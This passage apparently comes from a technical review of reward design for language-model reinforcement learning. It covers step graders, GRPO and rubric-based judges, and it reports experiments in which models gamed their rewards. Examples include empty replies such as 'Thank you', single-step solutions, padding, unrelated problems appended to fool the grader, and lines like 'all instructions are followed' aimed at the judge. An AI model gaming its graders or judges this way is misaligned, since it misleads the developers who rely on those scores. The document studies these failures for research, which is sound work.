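The theory doesn't fully cover this method. Setlur and colleagues credit each step with its own progress and the eventual outcome, but not with the progress of later steps. If a step raises the prover's chance of success from 0.2 to 0.6 and the next lowers it to 0.1, the first keeps its full bonus of 0.4, although the two steps together lowered the chance. The proof by Jia and colleagues covers the sum of all the progress rewards, so it doesn't directly apply. *Rewarding Progress* separately proves, roughly, that each update helps more when the prover's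 chance of success differs clearly between the model's possible steps and those differences don't conflict too much with the model's own prospects.

The other gap is that a neural network estimates the progress. In the theorem by Jia and colleagues, the possible loss grows with the length of the task, the size of the estimation errors, and how much more often some policy could take a given step than that step appears in the data used to check the estimates. If a policy can take a step that never appears in those data, the last quantity is infinite and the theorem puts no limit on the loss. This happens when a model discovers a strange phrase, absent from those data, that the estimator overrates.

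Even exact progress rewards inherit the flaws of the outcome reward. If the prover sometimes passes the tests by storing the expected outputs, a step that sets up this cheat raises the prover's chance of passing, so it counts as progress. To penalise that step, the designer has to judge it by some standard other than the outcome, as when training uses approval of individual steps.

### Whether step scores are needed at all

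For offline learning, where the attempts have already been collected, Jia and colleagues challenge the claim that learning from outcomes alone takes far more data. That claim is one argument for accepting the risks of local signals. Their method takes attempts with only a total score and finds step rewards that add up to those totals as closely as possible. Any algorithm that needs step scores can then use these inferred rewards.

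A policy may combine familiar steps into a sequence that is very rare in the data. Suppose a task has 20 steps with two options each, the situation at each step doesn't depend on earlier choices, and the recorded attempts chose at random. A policy that always takes the better option makes each of its choices twice as often as the recorded attempts did, but it produces its complete sequence about a million times as often ($2^{20}$). A naive analysis of learning from total rewards depends on the million-fold ratio for whole sequences, but Jia and colleagues prove a bound that depends instead on the twofold ratio for single steps. Their proof shows that errors in the inferred step rewards, which could cancel within a total and go unnoticed, can't keep cancelling across many attempts that pass through the same state by different routes.

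They conclude that outcome supervision needs no more data than step supervision, up to polynomial factors in the number of steps. For a given error, the data requirement can grow under their bound with the cube of the number of steps, so a task ten times as long might need up to a thousand times as many attempts.

The result is also weaker for language models than it first appears. When the state contains all the text so far, reaching the last state means having produced the whole sequence, and Jia and colleagues acknowledge that the two measures of coverage are then essentially the same. The theorem also assumes that the total reward is the sum of the true step rewards, so it does not address gaming and only weakens one reason for using local signals.

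*GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model* (Sullivan and Koller, 2025) shows that GRPO already extracts some step information from outcome rewards. When several attempts at a problem begin with the same words, training treats that shared opening as a step and effectively rewards it with their average outcome.

In the earlier group of four attempts, the one success has an advantage of 1.73 and each failure has an advantage of −0.58. If the success and one failure share an opening, its tokens receive both advantages, which average 0.58. Scoring the opening by its own success rate gives the same number. That rate is 0.5, the group's average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so the advantage is (0.5 − 0.25)/0.433 = 0.58. GRPO therefore encourages the failed attempt's opening, even though it nominally gives every token of that attempt the same negative credit.

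The equivalence is exact if the algorithm weights all tokens in the group equally and makes one update per batch. It is useful only if attempts share openings, and Sullivan and Koller found that they often did in training runs with groups of 6 and 36 attempts. They also found that openings shared by many attempts have a disproportionate influence, because each attempt contributes separately to the update. Training can even discourage the opening of a successful attempt because most others that began the same way failed. Correcting for this improved accuracy and made training about twice as fast.

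These hidden step scores are averages of real outcomes, so there is no separate step grader for the model to fool. But if the outcome reward has an exploit, GRPO will reinforce the openings that tend to lead to that exploit.

### How soon training finds solutions and exploits

Outcomes can carry information about individual steps, but that information doesn't help if every attempt fails, because an all-or-nothing reward gives no learning signal until an attempt succeeds. It then reinforces whatever worked, even if that was gaming the reward.

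*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates the effect on one problem from the AIME, an American mathematics competition. The task is to count the pairs of whole numbers between −100 and 100 that satisfy a given equation. A model with 7 billion parameters solved it in 3.9% of attempts before training and in 10.2% after training with an all-or-nothing reward. When a judge model instead gave partial credit during training for reaching any of five intermediate results, the success rate rose to 92.2%.

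This was close to an ideal case for local signals. The researchers knew the solution, designed the partial credit around it, and tested the model on the problem it had trained on. In a simpler task, where a model had to produce an exact film quotation, they rewarded closeness to the target text. A small model succeeded nearly 50% of the time with this reward, compared with about 10% with an all-or-nothing reward. But when they trained the model beforehand to produce the quotation more often, the all-or-nothing reward worked better, probably because the closeness reward was almost as high for near misses as for the exact words.

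Local rewards can reduce gaming of the outcome reward by helping a model find an honest solution sooner. In a hypothetical task, suppose a model finds an honest solution once in 10,000 attempts and a way to cheat the tests once in 1,000. It will find the cheat first about ten times in eleven. If partial credit for honest steps raises the chance of an honest solution to one in 100 before the model has found either, it will find the honest solution first about ten times in eleven. The model may still find the cheat later in training, but there is little pressure to switch to it if the honest solution already earns full marks.

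Partial credit can also lead a model to find exploits earlier in training. If it rewards steps that honest and dishonest solutions share, such as reading the test files, it makes both more likely. It also creates new exploits, such as the programs that printed "0" in the *Agnostics* run. These are often the easiest to find because they don't require a complete solution.

Clay and colleagues also trained a model after suppressing its ability to solve the competition problem. With the all-or-nothing reward, it learned nothing. With partial credit, its average reward climbed steadily to about 0.6, but it never solved the problem. The researchers interpret this as the model relearning real intermediate steps, so it may not have been gaming. But anyone who saw only the reward curve would have thought the model was making steady progress towards a solution.

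## Experiments that grade the steps of a solution

Researchers began grading steps because a model can reach a right answer through wrong reasoning, and an answer checker will still reward it. Uesato and colleagues (2022), in *Solving Math Word Problems with Process- and Outcome-Based Feedback*, measured how often this happens on grade-school problems. In the best earlier results, 14.0% of the solutions with a right answer contained a reasoning error, and the team cut this to 3.4%. Feedback on final answers alone led to about as many right answers as feedback on steps, and took less labelling. The team needed either human feedback on the steps or a learned grader that imitated that feedback to get sound reasoning as well.

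In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman and colleagues (2023) trained a step grader on about 800,000 human judgements of single steps. They had a model generate up to 1,860 solutions to each competition problem and used the grader to pick one. Its pick was right for 78.2% of problems, compared with 72.4% for a grader trained on final answers and 69.6% for choosing the most common answer.

That experiment used the grader only to select answers, and a grader that selects well can still make a poor reward. Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, built a step grader that picked a right solution for 62.6% of problems in the MATH benchmark when choosing among 1,024 attempts, compared with 42.4% for a single attempt. Yet when they trained models on this grader's scores, the models learned to exploit it. Selection doesn't change how often a model produces an exploit, but training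 can make a rare exploit common. The survey by Liu and colleagues likewise reports that step graders are often better than outcome graders at selecting answers, but that their advantage in training is less clear.

DeepSeek-AI also had reasons besides gaming for dropping step graders from its work on R1. Steps in general reasoning are hard to define and hard to check, because automatic labels may be poor and human labelling does not scale. Retraining the grader to keep up with the model would also take computing power and complicate the pipeline. The company accepted that step graders help to rank finished answers, but it published no measurements from its attempts to train with them.

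### Adding, averaging or taking the minimum

Cheng and colleagues trace much of the trouble to how training combines the step scores. They trained their grader on the human labels from *Let's Verify Step by Step* and used it to train three Qwen models, with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters, on about 8,000 competition problems. The usual rule credits each step with the sum of its own score and all later ones. Under this rule, training collapsed at round 25, where a round is one batch of attempts and the update that follows. By round 80, the 7-billion-parameter mathematics model averaged about 30% on five benchmarks, down from 39.5% before training.

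PURE replaces the sum of a solution's step scores with the lowest one. The same model reached 49.3% with PURE, slightly above the 48.3% it reached when trained with an answer checker. On MATH problems, PURE matched the accuracy of training with the checker in about 30% as many rounds.

To see why the choice matters, suppose a solution has four steps that score 0.9, 0.9, 0.2 and 0.9. The model could pad it with six harmless steps that score 0.9 each, or leave out the weak step.

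| Reward | Original solution | Six steps added | Weak step left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of the scores | 2.9 | 8.3 | 2.7 |
| Mean | 0.725 | 0.83 | 0.9 |
| Minimum | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.9 |

Padding the solution with extra steps nearly triples the sum of the step scores. It also raises the mean, because the extra steps dilute the weak one, but it leaves the minimum unchanged. However, the minimum rises to 0.9 if the model omits the weak step, even when the solution is incomplete without it.

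In practice, PURE uses a smooth version of the minimum. It multiplies each score $r_i$ by a weight that is largest for the lowest score:

$$r_i^* = \frac{e^{-r_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{-r_j/T}}\;r_i, \qquad T = 0.1.$$

The original solution then earns 0.202 in total and the padded one 0.206, so a trace of the incentive to pad remains.

The collapsed runs failed because the models learned to write introductory thinking and never solve the problem, not because of padding. This is the first of three exploits that Cheng and colleagues describe. Suppose an attempt opens with two steps of general thinking, which score 0.6 each, followed by two mistakes, which score −0.3 and −0.2. If each step's credit is its own score plus all later scores, the credits are 0.7, 0.1, −0.5 and −0.2. Training therefore encourages the opening and discourages the attempt at a solution. Under PURE's rule, every step up to and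 including the worst one gets the minimum score and later steps get nothing, so the credits are −0.3, −0.3, −0.3 and 0. The opening is now penalized along with the first mistake, as it would be with an answer checker.

The second exploit came from the baseline, the average that the algorithm subtracts to judge whether an attempt did better than the others. In one version, the researchers took the other attempts' average score per step and subtracted it once for every step. If that average is 0.05 and two attempts both total 0.2, an attempt with one step ends up at 0.15 and an attempt with ten steps at −0.3. The model learned to write its whole solution as a single step, so the grader could no longer score the parts separately. A baseline that did not depend on the number of steps avoided the problem.

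Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025), in *ScalePRM*, saw the number of steps both rise and fall. Their grader is a language model that writes a verdict on each step and then a final verdict on the solution. One of their rewards gave 60% of the weight to the final verdict and 40% to the share of steps that the grader marked correct. Under this reward, the model being trained split simple operations into many small steps. Its solution to one problem grew from 19 steps at round 80 of training to 39 by round 270. If each version had two wrong steps, the share of correct steps would rise from 0.89 to 0.95 with no improvement in the mathematics. This reward produced the lowest accuracy of the four ways they tried to use the grader.

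Another of the four scored each step $+1/K$ if correct and $-1/K$ if wrong, where $K$ is the number of steps in the solution. A wholly correct solution therefore earns 1 in total whatever its length, which should discourage padding. But the algorithm normalises the step scores before adding them up, which can favour short solutions, as in the step-by-step version of GRPO. If one attempt is correct in a single step and another is correct in four, their normalised totals are 2 and −2. The model put its entire solution into one step. The grader also tended to mark the beginning of that step correct, which was enough to earn the reward.

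A model can inflate the number of steps without the grader making any mistake. If it adds up three numbers in two stages instead of one, a perfect grader will mark both stages correct, and the share of correct steps will go up. The single-step collapse in the example doesn't depend on a grading mistake either, since both solutions are entirely correct. A better grader would not remove these exploits, because they come from splitting the reward. They could not arise if the designer rewarded only the final answer.

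Rahman and colleagues had more success with a reward that used the step verdicts to correct the final one. Correct steps in a failed solution received no penalty, and wrong steps in a successful one received no credit. Without a penalty for extra steps, this reward also led to ever longer solutions, because the grader found few errors in long ones. But it achieved the best accuracy of the four, averaging 44.0% on three benchmarks, compared with 41.1% for the final verdict alone.

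### Saying nothing and sounding right

Taking the minimum delayed gaming in the PURE experiments but did not prevent it. At round 270, the step scores rose while the share of right answers fell sharply. The model had found the third exploit, replying "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing at all. The grader scores each step without access to what comes next, so it gave these replies high marks even though no solution followed. This happened in every run that relied on the step grader alone. Cheng and colleagues report the best saved version of each model, so the 49.3% describes the model before it failed. Without an answer checker, it would have been harder to know when to stop training.

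Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Under Attack*, produced the same failure with a different grader. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on problems from the AIME, an American math competition, using only a grader's score. One of their graders, from the Qwen family, looks for the first error in a solution, so they used its lowest step score as the reward. The reward reached 1.0 within 100 rounds and accuracy fell to zero. Every response was the sentence "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step," which contains no error.

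Their other grader, from the Skywork family, estimates the chance of eventual success, so they used its score for the last step. The reward rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8, while accuracy never exceeded 3% to 4%. The responses were long and looked like serious mathematics, so a person who glanced at them might well miss the gaming, though they would spot the empty sentence at once.

To find out what the Skywork grader was rewarding, Tiwari and colleagues had another model reword the trained model's solutions without changing the mathematics. On problems outside the training set, the average score rose from 0.246 to 0.641 with training, then fell to 0.472 after rewording. So 0.169 of the 0.395 gain, or 43%, depended on wording. Rewording ordinary solutions lowered the score from a larger Skywork grader by only 0.02 on average, so rewording doesn't generally lower scores this much. The other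 57% of the gain survived rewording, but this doesn't show that the model reasoned better, because it still solved almost none of its training problems.

Graders can also seem robust in tests and then fail in training. Tiwari and colleagues searched for strings of 100 tokens that would raise the scores of wrong solutions. On new problems, the best string raised the small Skywork grader's average score from 0.305 to 0.924, while the Qwen grader's fell slightly, from 0.287 to 0.245. Yet after fewer than 100 rounds of training, the Qwen grader gave full marks to an empty sentence. The likely reason is that the attack had to leave the wrong steps in place, and one bad step is enough to keep the minimum step score low. The model being trained had no such restriction and removed the steps. Another of their tests might have given a better warning. When they showed the Qwen grader the solution without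 the question, its score fell by only 0.07 on average.

The model was small and the problems were far beyond it, so it had little chance of raising its score by solving them under any reward. Cheng and colleagues used models that could already solve many of their training problems, and their minimum-based reward lasted 270 rounds. The graders were different, so the comparison is only suggestive, but it fits the argument that a model is less likely to find an exploit first when it can solve the problems honestly.

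### Keeping an answer checker in the loop

In a third arrangement, Cheng and colleagues used step scores on every problem and also checked the final answers on about 800 of the 8,000. Training remained as stable as with the answer checker alone, and the 7-billion-parameter mathematics model averaged 53.3% across five benchmarks, their best result. Most of its lead came from one benchmark, AMC23, where it scored 82.5% and the other two methods each scored 60%. On the remaining four, it averaged 46.0% and the others about 45.3%. But the mixture also came first overall on both of the other models, by two to three points. The third exploit, an empty reply, earns nothing from an answer checker, so even occasional checks penalise it.

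The checker also had a weakness. In a run with the mixed reward and step scores at double their usual size, wrong answers grew longer and more repetitive for some time without causing trouble. At round 361, the checker began to pass some long, highly repetitive responses because their final answers matched. By round 365, training had collapsed and the model was useless. The researchers tried using a program to detect such responses and give them zero, but the model learned to repeat itself in ways the program missed. The step grader could in principle have caught the repetition, but its training data contained no such examples.

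*VeriGate* (Agrawal, Liu and Huang, 2026) uses the step grader's scores only when every attempt at a problem is wrong, because GRPO then learns nothing from the answer checker's reward. If some attempts are right and others wrong, the method is ordinary GRPO. Hard problems often produce no correct attempts. A model that solves a problem 5% of the time fails all eight of eight attempts about 66% of the time. Before training, the paper's 1.5-billion-parameter model failed every attempt on 45.6% of the MATH problems.

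They tested the method with and without this gate. They also compared it with the more common practice of multiplying the step scores into one reward for the whole solution. The averages below are over six mathematics benchmarks.

| Reward for the 1.5-billion-parameter model | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Answer checker alone | 24.8% |
| Step scores multiplied into one number, always | 10.0% |
| Step scores multiplied into one number, only when every attempt fails | 26.7% |
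| Credit for each step, always | 21.7% |
| Credit for each step, only when every attempt fails (VeriGate) | 27.8% |

The gate accounts for most of the difference. Both uses of the step grader produced a better model than training with the answer checker alone when the gate was included, and a worse one when it was not. The paper's headline improvement of about 20% is an average of relative gains, dominated by a large jump on one benchmark. The absolute gain is three points, and a variant of GRPO without any step scores reached 26.6%. With a 7-billion-parameter model, multiplying the scores lowered the result by only about one point. The team trained that model by adjusting a small set of added weights, which may have limited how much it could game the grader.

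Even a grader that can be gamed may help where the answer checker gives no signal. Agrawal and colleagues collected 2,969 MATH problems that the small model had failed on every attempt and trained it only on those. The model averaged 14.9% when trained with the answer checker, 23.4% with the multiplied step scores, and 24.7% with VeriGate.

Agrawal and colleagues also prove that VeriGate's normalised credits stay the same if the model finds a trick that adds the same amount to every step's credit or multiplies every credit by the same positive number. This doesn't protect against padding, because VeriGate gives each step the sum of its own score and all later ones, so length still affects the credits. Suppose two attempts both fail, one with four steps and one with ten, and every step scores 0.9. The credits run from 3.6 down to 0.9 in the short attempt and from 9.0 down to 0.9 in the long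 one, with an overall average of 4.18. Every step of the short attempt is below average, and the first six steps of the long attempt are above it, so training would favour the longer failure. The gate limits the damage, because the step scores no longer count for a problem once an attempt at it succeeds.

Length was also a problem in the runs with multiplied scores, where wrong solutions that the grader rated highly were generally longer than other wrong solutions, in both words and steps. The formula doesn't explain this, because multiplying by further scores of at most 1 can't raise the total. The grader itself probably overrated long, well-structured writing.

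A second grader can help expose this. Solutions from the model trained on multiplied scores averaged 0.51 on the grader used in training but only 0.03 on an independent one. Solutions from the model trained with VeriGate averaged 0.20 and 0.14. Agrawal and colleagues see this as evidence that VeriGate improved the model's reasoning. But the two models gave right answers about equally often, in 1.7% and 1.6% of cases, so the claim depends on trusting the second grader.

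### Whether the splitting or the grader is to blame

Most of these comparisons set a learned step grader against an exact answer checker, so they can't show whether the gaming came from splitting the reward or from using a learned grader. Some of the best-known failures involve hardly any splitting. In *Reward Under Attack*, the grader scored each step, but GRPO received a single number for each attempt, either the lowest step score or the last, so the reward had the form of an outcome reward.

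Rahman and colleagues come closest to separating the two. They trained three learned graders from the same base model. One gave only a final verdict, one judged each step before its final verdict, and one also explained each judgement. In this comparison, the reward depended only on the final verdict in all three runs, so it was equally coarse. With no rules on the format of a response, all three runs ended in gaming, and accuracy fell to nearly zero. The model being trained would try the problem, then append an unrelated problem that it could solve, and the grader would award full marks.

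Gaming on this scale therefore doesn't require splitting the reward, and a learned outcome grader is vulnerable too. However, the outcome grader wasn't exploited until about round 400, while within 50 to 100 rounds solutions were getting full reward from the graders that judged steps. Judging step by step somehow made the exploit easier to find, possibly because the appended problem contributed a series of sound steps, which made a favourable final verdict more likely. The graders that judged steps didn't give a finer reward than the outcome grader, so the difference lay in how the graders reached their verdicts.

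A few fixed rules closed this exploit by requiring each response to contain exactly one answer, with nothing after it. A model trained with the grader that explained its judgements then averaged 47.4% on six benchmarks, compared with 43.9% for a model trained with an answer checker that had the correct answers. On three benchmarks, training with the explaining grader led to 41.1% accuracy, compared with 34.0% for the learned grader that judged steps without explaining and 33.5% for the one that gave only a verdict. Most of the improvement therefore came from the explanations, since judging the steps added almost nothing by itself.

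Rahman and colleagues also tried an outcome reward with no learned grader and no known answers. The model wrote sixteen solutions to each problem, and those with the most common answer earned the reward. This worked at first, but after 150 rounds the model gave the same wrong answer every time. A fixed rule therefore does not prevent gaming if it checks the wrong thing.

The VeriGate results allow the opposite comparison, with the same grader but different degrees of splitting. Without the gate, crediting each step led to 21.7% accuracy and giving the whole solution one multiplied score led to 10.0%, so finer splitting did less harm here. The gap may not be due to splitting alone, because the first method adds the step scores and the second multiplies them. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the view that dividing a learned reward more finely always makes gaming worse.

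The remaining combination is a fixed rule that scores the steps, and there is little evidence on it. *Toward Honest Language Models for Deductive Reasoning* (Liu, Dhole and colleagues, 2025) used puzzles in which a model works out the price of a dish from a chain of statements about other dishes. Half of the puzzles are missing a link, so the right answer is "Unknown". When the reward depended only on the final answer, all three models learned to say "Unknown" every time, which is right half the time and requires no reasoning.

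Each intermediate price in such a puzzle has one correct value, so a simple program can check it. The researchers tried step rewards based on these values, on judge models, and on a measure of the model's own uncertainty. They found that none of these gave a useful training signal for any of the three models, or on a separate set of logic puzzles. They publish no figures for these attempts, so we can't tell whether the models gamed the step rewards or failed to earn them. Adding a correct worked solution to every group of attempts did work, so that GRPO always had a success to compare with the failures. On the price puzzles, this raised accuracy from 50% to between 61% and 99%, depending on the model.

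## Experiments that split quality into a rubric

An answer checker works only on questions with one right answer. Requests for medical advice or essays rarely have one, so developers often train on a judge model's verdicts and give the judge a rubric that lists what to look for.

### From a list of criteria to a reward

Most training rubrics apply to a single question. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, had language models write 7 to 20 criteria per question and label each as essential, important, optional or a pitfall to avoid. During training, a judge model marks each criterion yes or no for each attempt. The reward is the total weight of the criteria the attempt meets, divided by the total weight of all the criteria. An attempt meets a pitfall criterion by avoiding the pitfall.

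*Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a girl with pain at the inner corner of the eye, chills and double vision. The likely diagnosis is cavernous sinus thrombosis, a dangerous clot in a vein behind the eyes. The table applies four of the paper's nine criteria to two hypothetical answers.

| Criterion | Weight | Careful answer | Padded answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names the right diagnosis | 3 | Yes | Yes |
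| Calls it a medical emergency | 3 | Yes | Yes |
| Mentions high-dose intravenous antibiotics | 1 | Yes | Yes |
| Includes a disclaimer or advice to seek care | 2 | No | Yes |
| Reward | | 0.78 | 1.00 |

The careful answer is accurate but has no disclaimer. The padded one meets all four criteria, then adds a page on unrelated conditions and recommends a dangerously low dose. None of the criteria covers those faults, so training would favour the padded answer. A fifth criterion that penalises a wrong dose, with a weight of 3, would reverse the order, giving the careful answer 10/12 (0.83) and the padded one 9/12 (0.75). This works only if someone foresees the mistake and the judge knows the right dose.

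### Credit for criteria the answer doesn't meet

A model can exploit a rubric by writing something that the judge wrongly counts as meeting a criterion, which is a gaming action in the economists' sense. It can also genuinely meet the criteria while getting worse at whatever the rubric omits, like the contractor who neglects unmeasured work. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) measured these two failures separately.

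They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with GRPO on about 12,500 medical questions and, in separate runs, on about 19,800 science questions. In each field, one run used GPT-4o-mini as the judge and another used GPT-OSS-120B, which is more accurate but more expensive. A panel of three frontier models from different families (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) also graded the answers with the same rubrics, but its grades did not affect training. On answers from the untrained model, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel's majority on 82.9% of medical criteria and 75.8% of science criteria. GPT-OSS-120B agreed on 92.1% in both fields.

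Every 25 steps, the researchers calculated the share of the model's newly gained rubric credit that all three panel members rejected. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science. For larger models (14 and 32 billion parameters) judged by GPT-4o-mini in medicine, the share also started near 39% and rose by about 25 points.

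Random mistakes by the judge can also produce such shares. Suppose a model keeps failing the same 100 criteria, and the judge wrongly credits a random 5% of them at each check. Each check will then add about five wrong credits. If the model has also learned to meet 20 other criteria since the last check, a fifth of the new credit is wrong without any gaming. The steady shares under the stronger judge may therefore be mostly noise. Even a rising share could mean only that real improvement has slowed, so that there are fewer valid new credits but just as many mistakes.

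But random mistakes don't persist, so they wouldn't keep pushing the total reward up. With GPT-4o-mini, the training reward kept climbing, while the panel's reward in medicine rose from 0.25 to 0.38 and then slipped to 0.36. Scores on HealthBench, a benchmark that uses rubrics written by doctors, showed a similar pattern, rising from 21.4% to 29.3% by step 200 and falling to 27.7% by step 450. By then, the model trained with the stronger judge scored 31.6%.

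Mahmoud and colleagues sorted 53,447 wrongly credited criteria by type. In 36% of cases, the criterion had several parts and the answer met only some of them. In 35%, the judge gave credit for something that the answer implied or left out, and in 29% it accepted a related idea or a mention of the general topic. The weaker judge made about seven times as many of these mistakes, but in nearly the same proportions. Most of the errors on criteria with several parts involved two conditions, of which the answer met only one. Splitting these criteria in two might narrow the room for gaming, because the judge would have to check each condition separately.

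The training reward did not show that the model had stopped improving, and having a panel of three frontier models mark every answer is expensive. A cheaper check is to have the model write answers with the rubric in view, then compare how likely it is to write those same answers with and without the rubric. In every run, this difference was smallest within 100 steps of the point where the panel's reward peaked.

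### Faults that the rubric leaves out

A better judge helped much less with what the rubrics omitted. When the panel of three models used the rubrics to compare answers from before and after medical training with GPT-OSS-120B, it preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions. Without the rubrics, the same panel preferred the untrained model on 78.4%. It also rated each answer from 1 to 7.

| Quality | Before training | After training |
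|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The likely reason is that 90.2% of the rubrics' weight rewarded answers for containing something, such as a fact or a disclaimer. Only 8.6% rewarded them for being correct or for leaving something out. Listing the facts an answer should include is easier than listing all the ways it could mislead. During training, the average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters, and the number of false claims rose along with the number of claims. Each added fact also made the answer less concise, so the measured and unmeasured tasks competed. Holmstrom and Milgrom recommend weaker incentives in such cases.

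The stronger judge still reduced the damage. The overall rating fell by 0.95 in medicine, compared with 2.26 under the weaker judge, GPT-4o-mini, and by 0.31 in science, compared with 1.65. Some of the decline under GPT-4o-mini probably came from text that fooled it. But even a perfectly accurate judge can't penalise a fault that no criterion mentions.

However, the judging without rubrics was not neutral. The instructions asked the panel to rate conciseness and to score a long answer with several errors below a short, accurate one. This is reasonable, but it counts against the kind of answer that the training produced. Mahmoud and colleagues also ran each set-up only once and didn't try rubrics with more weight on errors, so their explanation rests on correlations.

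### Planting a bias in the judge

Models have also learned to address the judge directly. In early experiments for *AdvancedIF* (2025), a model added lines such as "all instructions are followed" to its answers, even though the reward gave no credit for meeting only some of the criteria. *AdvancedIF* reports that adding two criteria telling the judge to look for such tricks solved the problem. The new criteria worked like the extra measure in Gibbons's example that recorded only the useless action.

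A real judge has many biases, which makes it hard to tell which one a model is exploiting. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, therefore planted one bias at a time. They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on health questions and instruction-following tasks. One judge scored each answer against the rubric, and another added a bonus of 0.5 if the answer had a particular feature. The researchers considered gaming to have started once the bonus had clearly raised the average reward and the feature had become common among high-scoring answers.

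The model exploited the bonus in six of eight runs. In the other two, it never discovered the bonus for a reassuring tone on the instruction tasks or for a rigid format on the health questions.

| Feature that earned the bonus | Task | Odds ratio | Step when gaming began |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reassuring closing phrases | Health | 1.02 | 68 |
| Particular words | Health | 0.91 | 91 |
| Particular words | Instructions | 1.09 | 116 |
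| Rigid three-part format | Instructions | 0.86 | 301 |
| Self-praise | Health | 0.57 | 460 |
| Self-praise | Instructions | 0.53 | 478 |

The odds ratio compares how common the feature was in good and bad answers during the first 60 steps. It is 1 if the feature was equally common in both, and would be 0.54 if 10% of good answers and 17% of bad ones praised themselves. Features that often appeared in good answers led to gaming sooner, probably because training reinforces everything in a successful answer, including incidental features. Six runs are too few to establish a precise relationship, but the gap between the early and late groups is large.

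Once gaming began, it usually spread quickly. The exception was the rigid format, which the model could produce only 66% of the time even when asked, compared with at least 95% for the other features. When the researchers changed the bonus to 0.3 or 1.0, a larger bonus led to earlier discovery but had little effect on how fast the gaming then spread. They didn't test bonuses small enough to show whether a low weight would prevent gaming altogether.

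The exploit that took longest to find did the most damage. Training without a planted bias raised the model's HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4. With a bonus for reassuring phrases, the score reached only 43.2, and with a bonus for self-praise, it fell to 36.1. Individual answers often looked fine, so the gaming was hard to notice. A monitor that examined samples from one step at a time missed three of the six cases, while an agent that compared early and late answers detected all six.

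Wang and colleagues added the bonus to the total score, so their experiment doesn't show whether splitting the rubric more finely makes a judge's bias worse. A bias that affects one criterion can distort only that criterion's share of the score, but one that affects every verdict acts like the single trick that gamed all the local measures in the contract model.

### Evidence in favour of rubrics

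Gunjal and colleagues found that rubrics worked better as a reward than a judge that simply rated each answer from 1 to 10, whether or not a reference answer was available. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 3,500 HealthBench questions and tested it on 1,000 others. Without reference answers, the model scored 23.9% when trained with the judge's ratings and 32.0% when trained with rubrics written by a language model. When the judge and the rubric writer were given reference answers, the scores rose to 31.7% and 35.9%, respectively.

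Any knowledge the rubric writer had that the judge lacked seems to explain little of the gain. Rubrics written by a model with only 7 billion parameters, without reference answers, still led to a score of 31.9%.

GPT-4o-mini was the judge in both training and testing, so a model that had learned to exploit the judge's mistakes could have scored well. Mahmoud and colleagues later found that this judge is easy to exploit. However, rubrics also improved results by up to 7% relative to the plain rating on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test with known answers, where exploiting a judge doesn't help. *Rubric-Grounded Reinforcement Learning* likewise reports gains on four reasoning benchmarks unrelated to the documents behind its rubrics.

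In the most successful version in *Rubrics as Rewards*, the judge read the whole rubric and then gave one rating from 1 to 10. This worked better than adding up separate verdicts. Since this version didn't split the reward, its advantage over the plain rating came from telling the judge what to look for.

Zhang and colleagues compared rubrics with a learned preference score, which comes from a neural network trained to predict which of two answers a judge would prefer. They begin with a theoretical result about which errors in a reward matter most. The training they analyse balances reward against staying close to the original model, and makes an answer with reward $r$ more likely by a factor proportional to $e^{r/\beta}$, where a smaller $\beta$ means stronger optimisation. If true quality $q$ and the reward both range evenly from 0 to 1, the average quality after training is

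$$\frac{\int_0^1 q(u)\,e^{u/\beta}\,du}{\int_0^1 e^{u/\beta}\,du},$$

where $q(u)$ is the true quality of an answer whose reward is $u$. The exponential gives most of the weight to answers with high rewards. With $\beta = 0.1$, a perfect reward leads to an average quality of 0.90. If the reward ranks the best 40% of answers in reverse order, the average falls to 0.69. Reversing the worst 40% has almost no effect.

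However, the theorem assumes that equally good answers get equal rewards, so it doesn't cover tricks that raise the reward of some answers but not of others that are just as good. The formula also shows that the outcome depends on which answers the reward ranks highest. A reward can rank excellent answers above good ones and still fail if it gives a worthless answer the top score, as the step graders did with empty replies.

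The researchers used this idea to improve their rubrics by asking GPT-4.1 to revise the criteria to distinguish the two answers that scored highest under the current rubric. In the example about the girl's eye, two strong answers originally scored 18 out of 20. The revised rubric also included urgent imaging, which only one answer mentioned, and the scores became 25 and 22 out of 27.

The table shows how an 8-billion-parameter model performed on health questions after training with each reward. The win rate is how often GPT-4.1 preferred its answers to those of a stronger version of the model.

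| Reward | Win rate | HealthBench score |
|---|---|---|
| Preference score trained on the model's own answers | 26.8% | 30.4% |
| Preference score trained on those and a stronger model's answers | 30.7% | 30.3% |
| Original rubric | 21.7% | 30.0% |
| Rubric revised with one pair of strong answers | 26.5% | 31.6% |
| Rubric revised with four varied pairs | 34.4% | 35.1% |

The original rubric did no better than the preference scores, so splitting quality into criteria didn't improve results by itself. In longer runs, models trained with the original rubric or one revised with a single pair improved early and then declined. Revising the rubric with several varied pairs delayed the decline but did not prevent it. GPT-4.1 wrote the criteria and judged the win rate, which may have favoured the rubrics, but the model trained with the most thoroughly revised rubric also scored highest on HealthBench.

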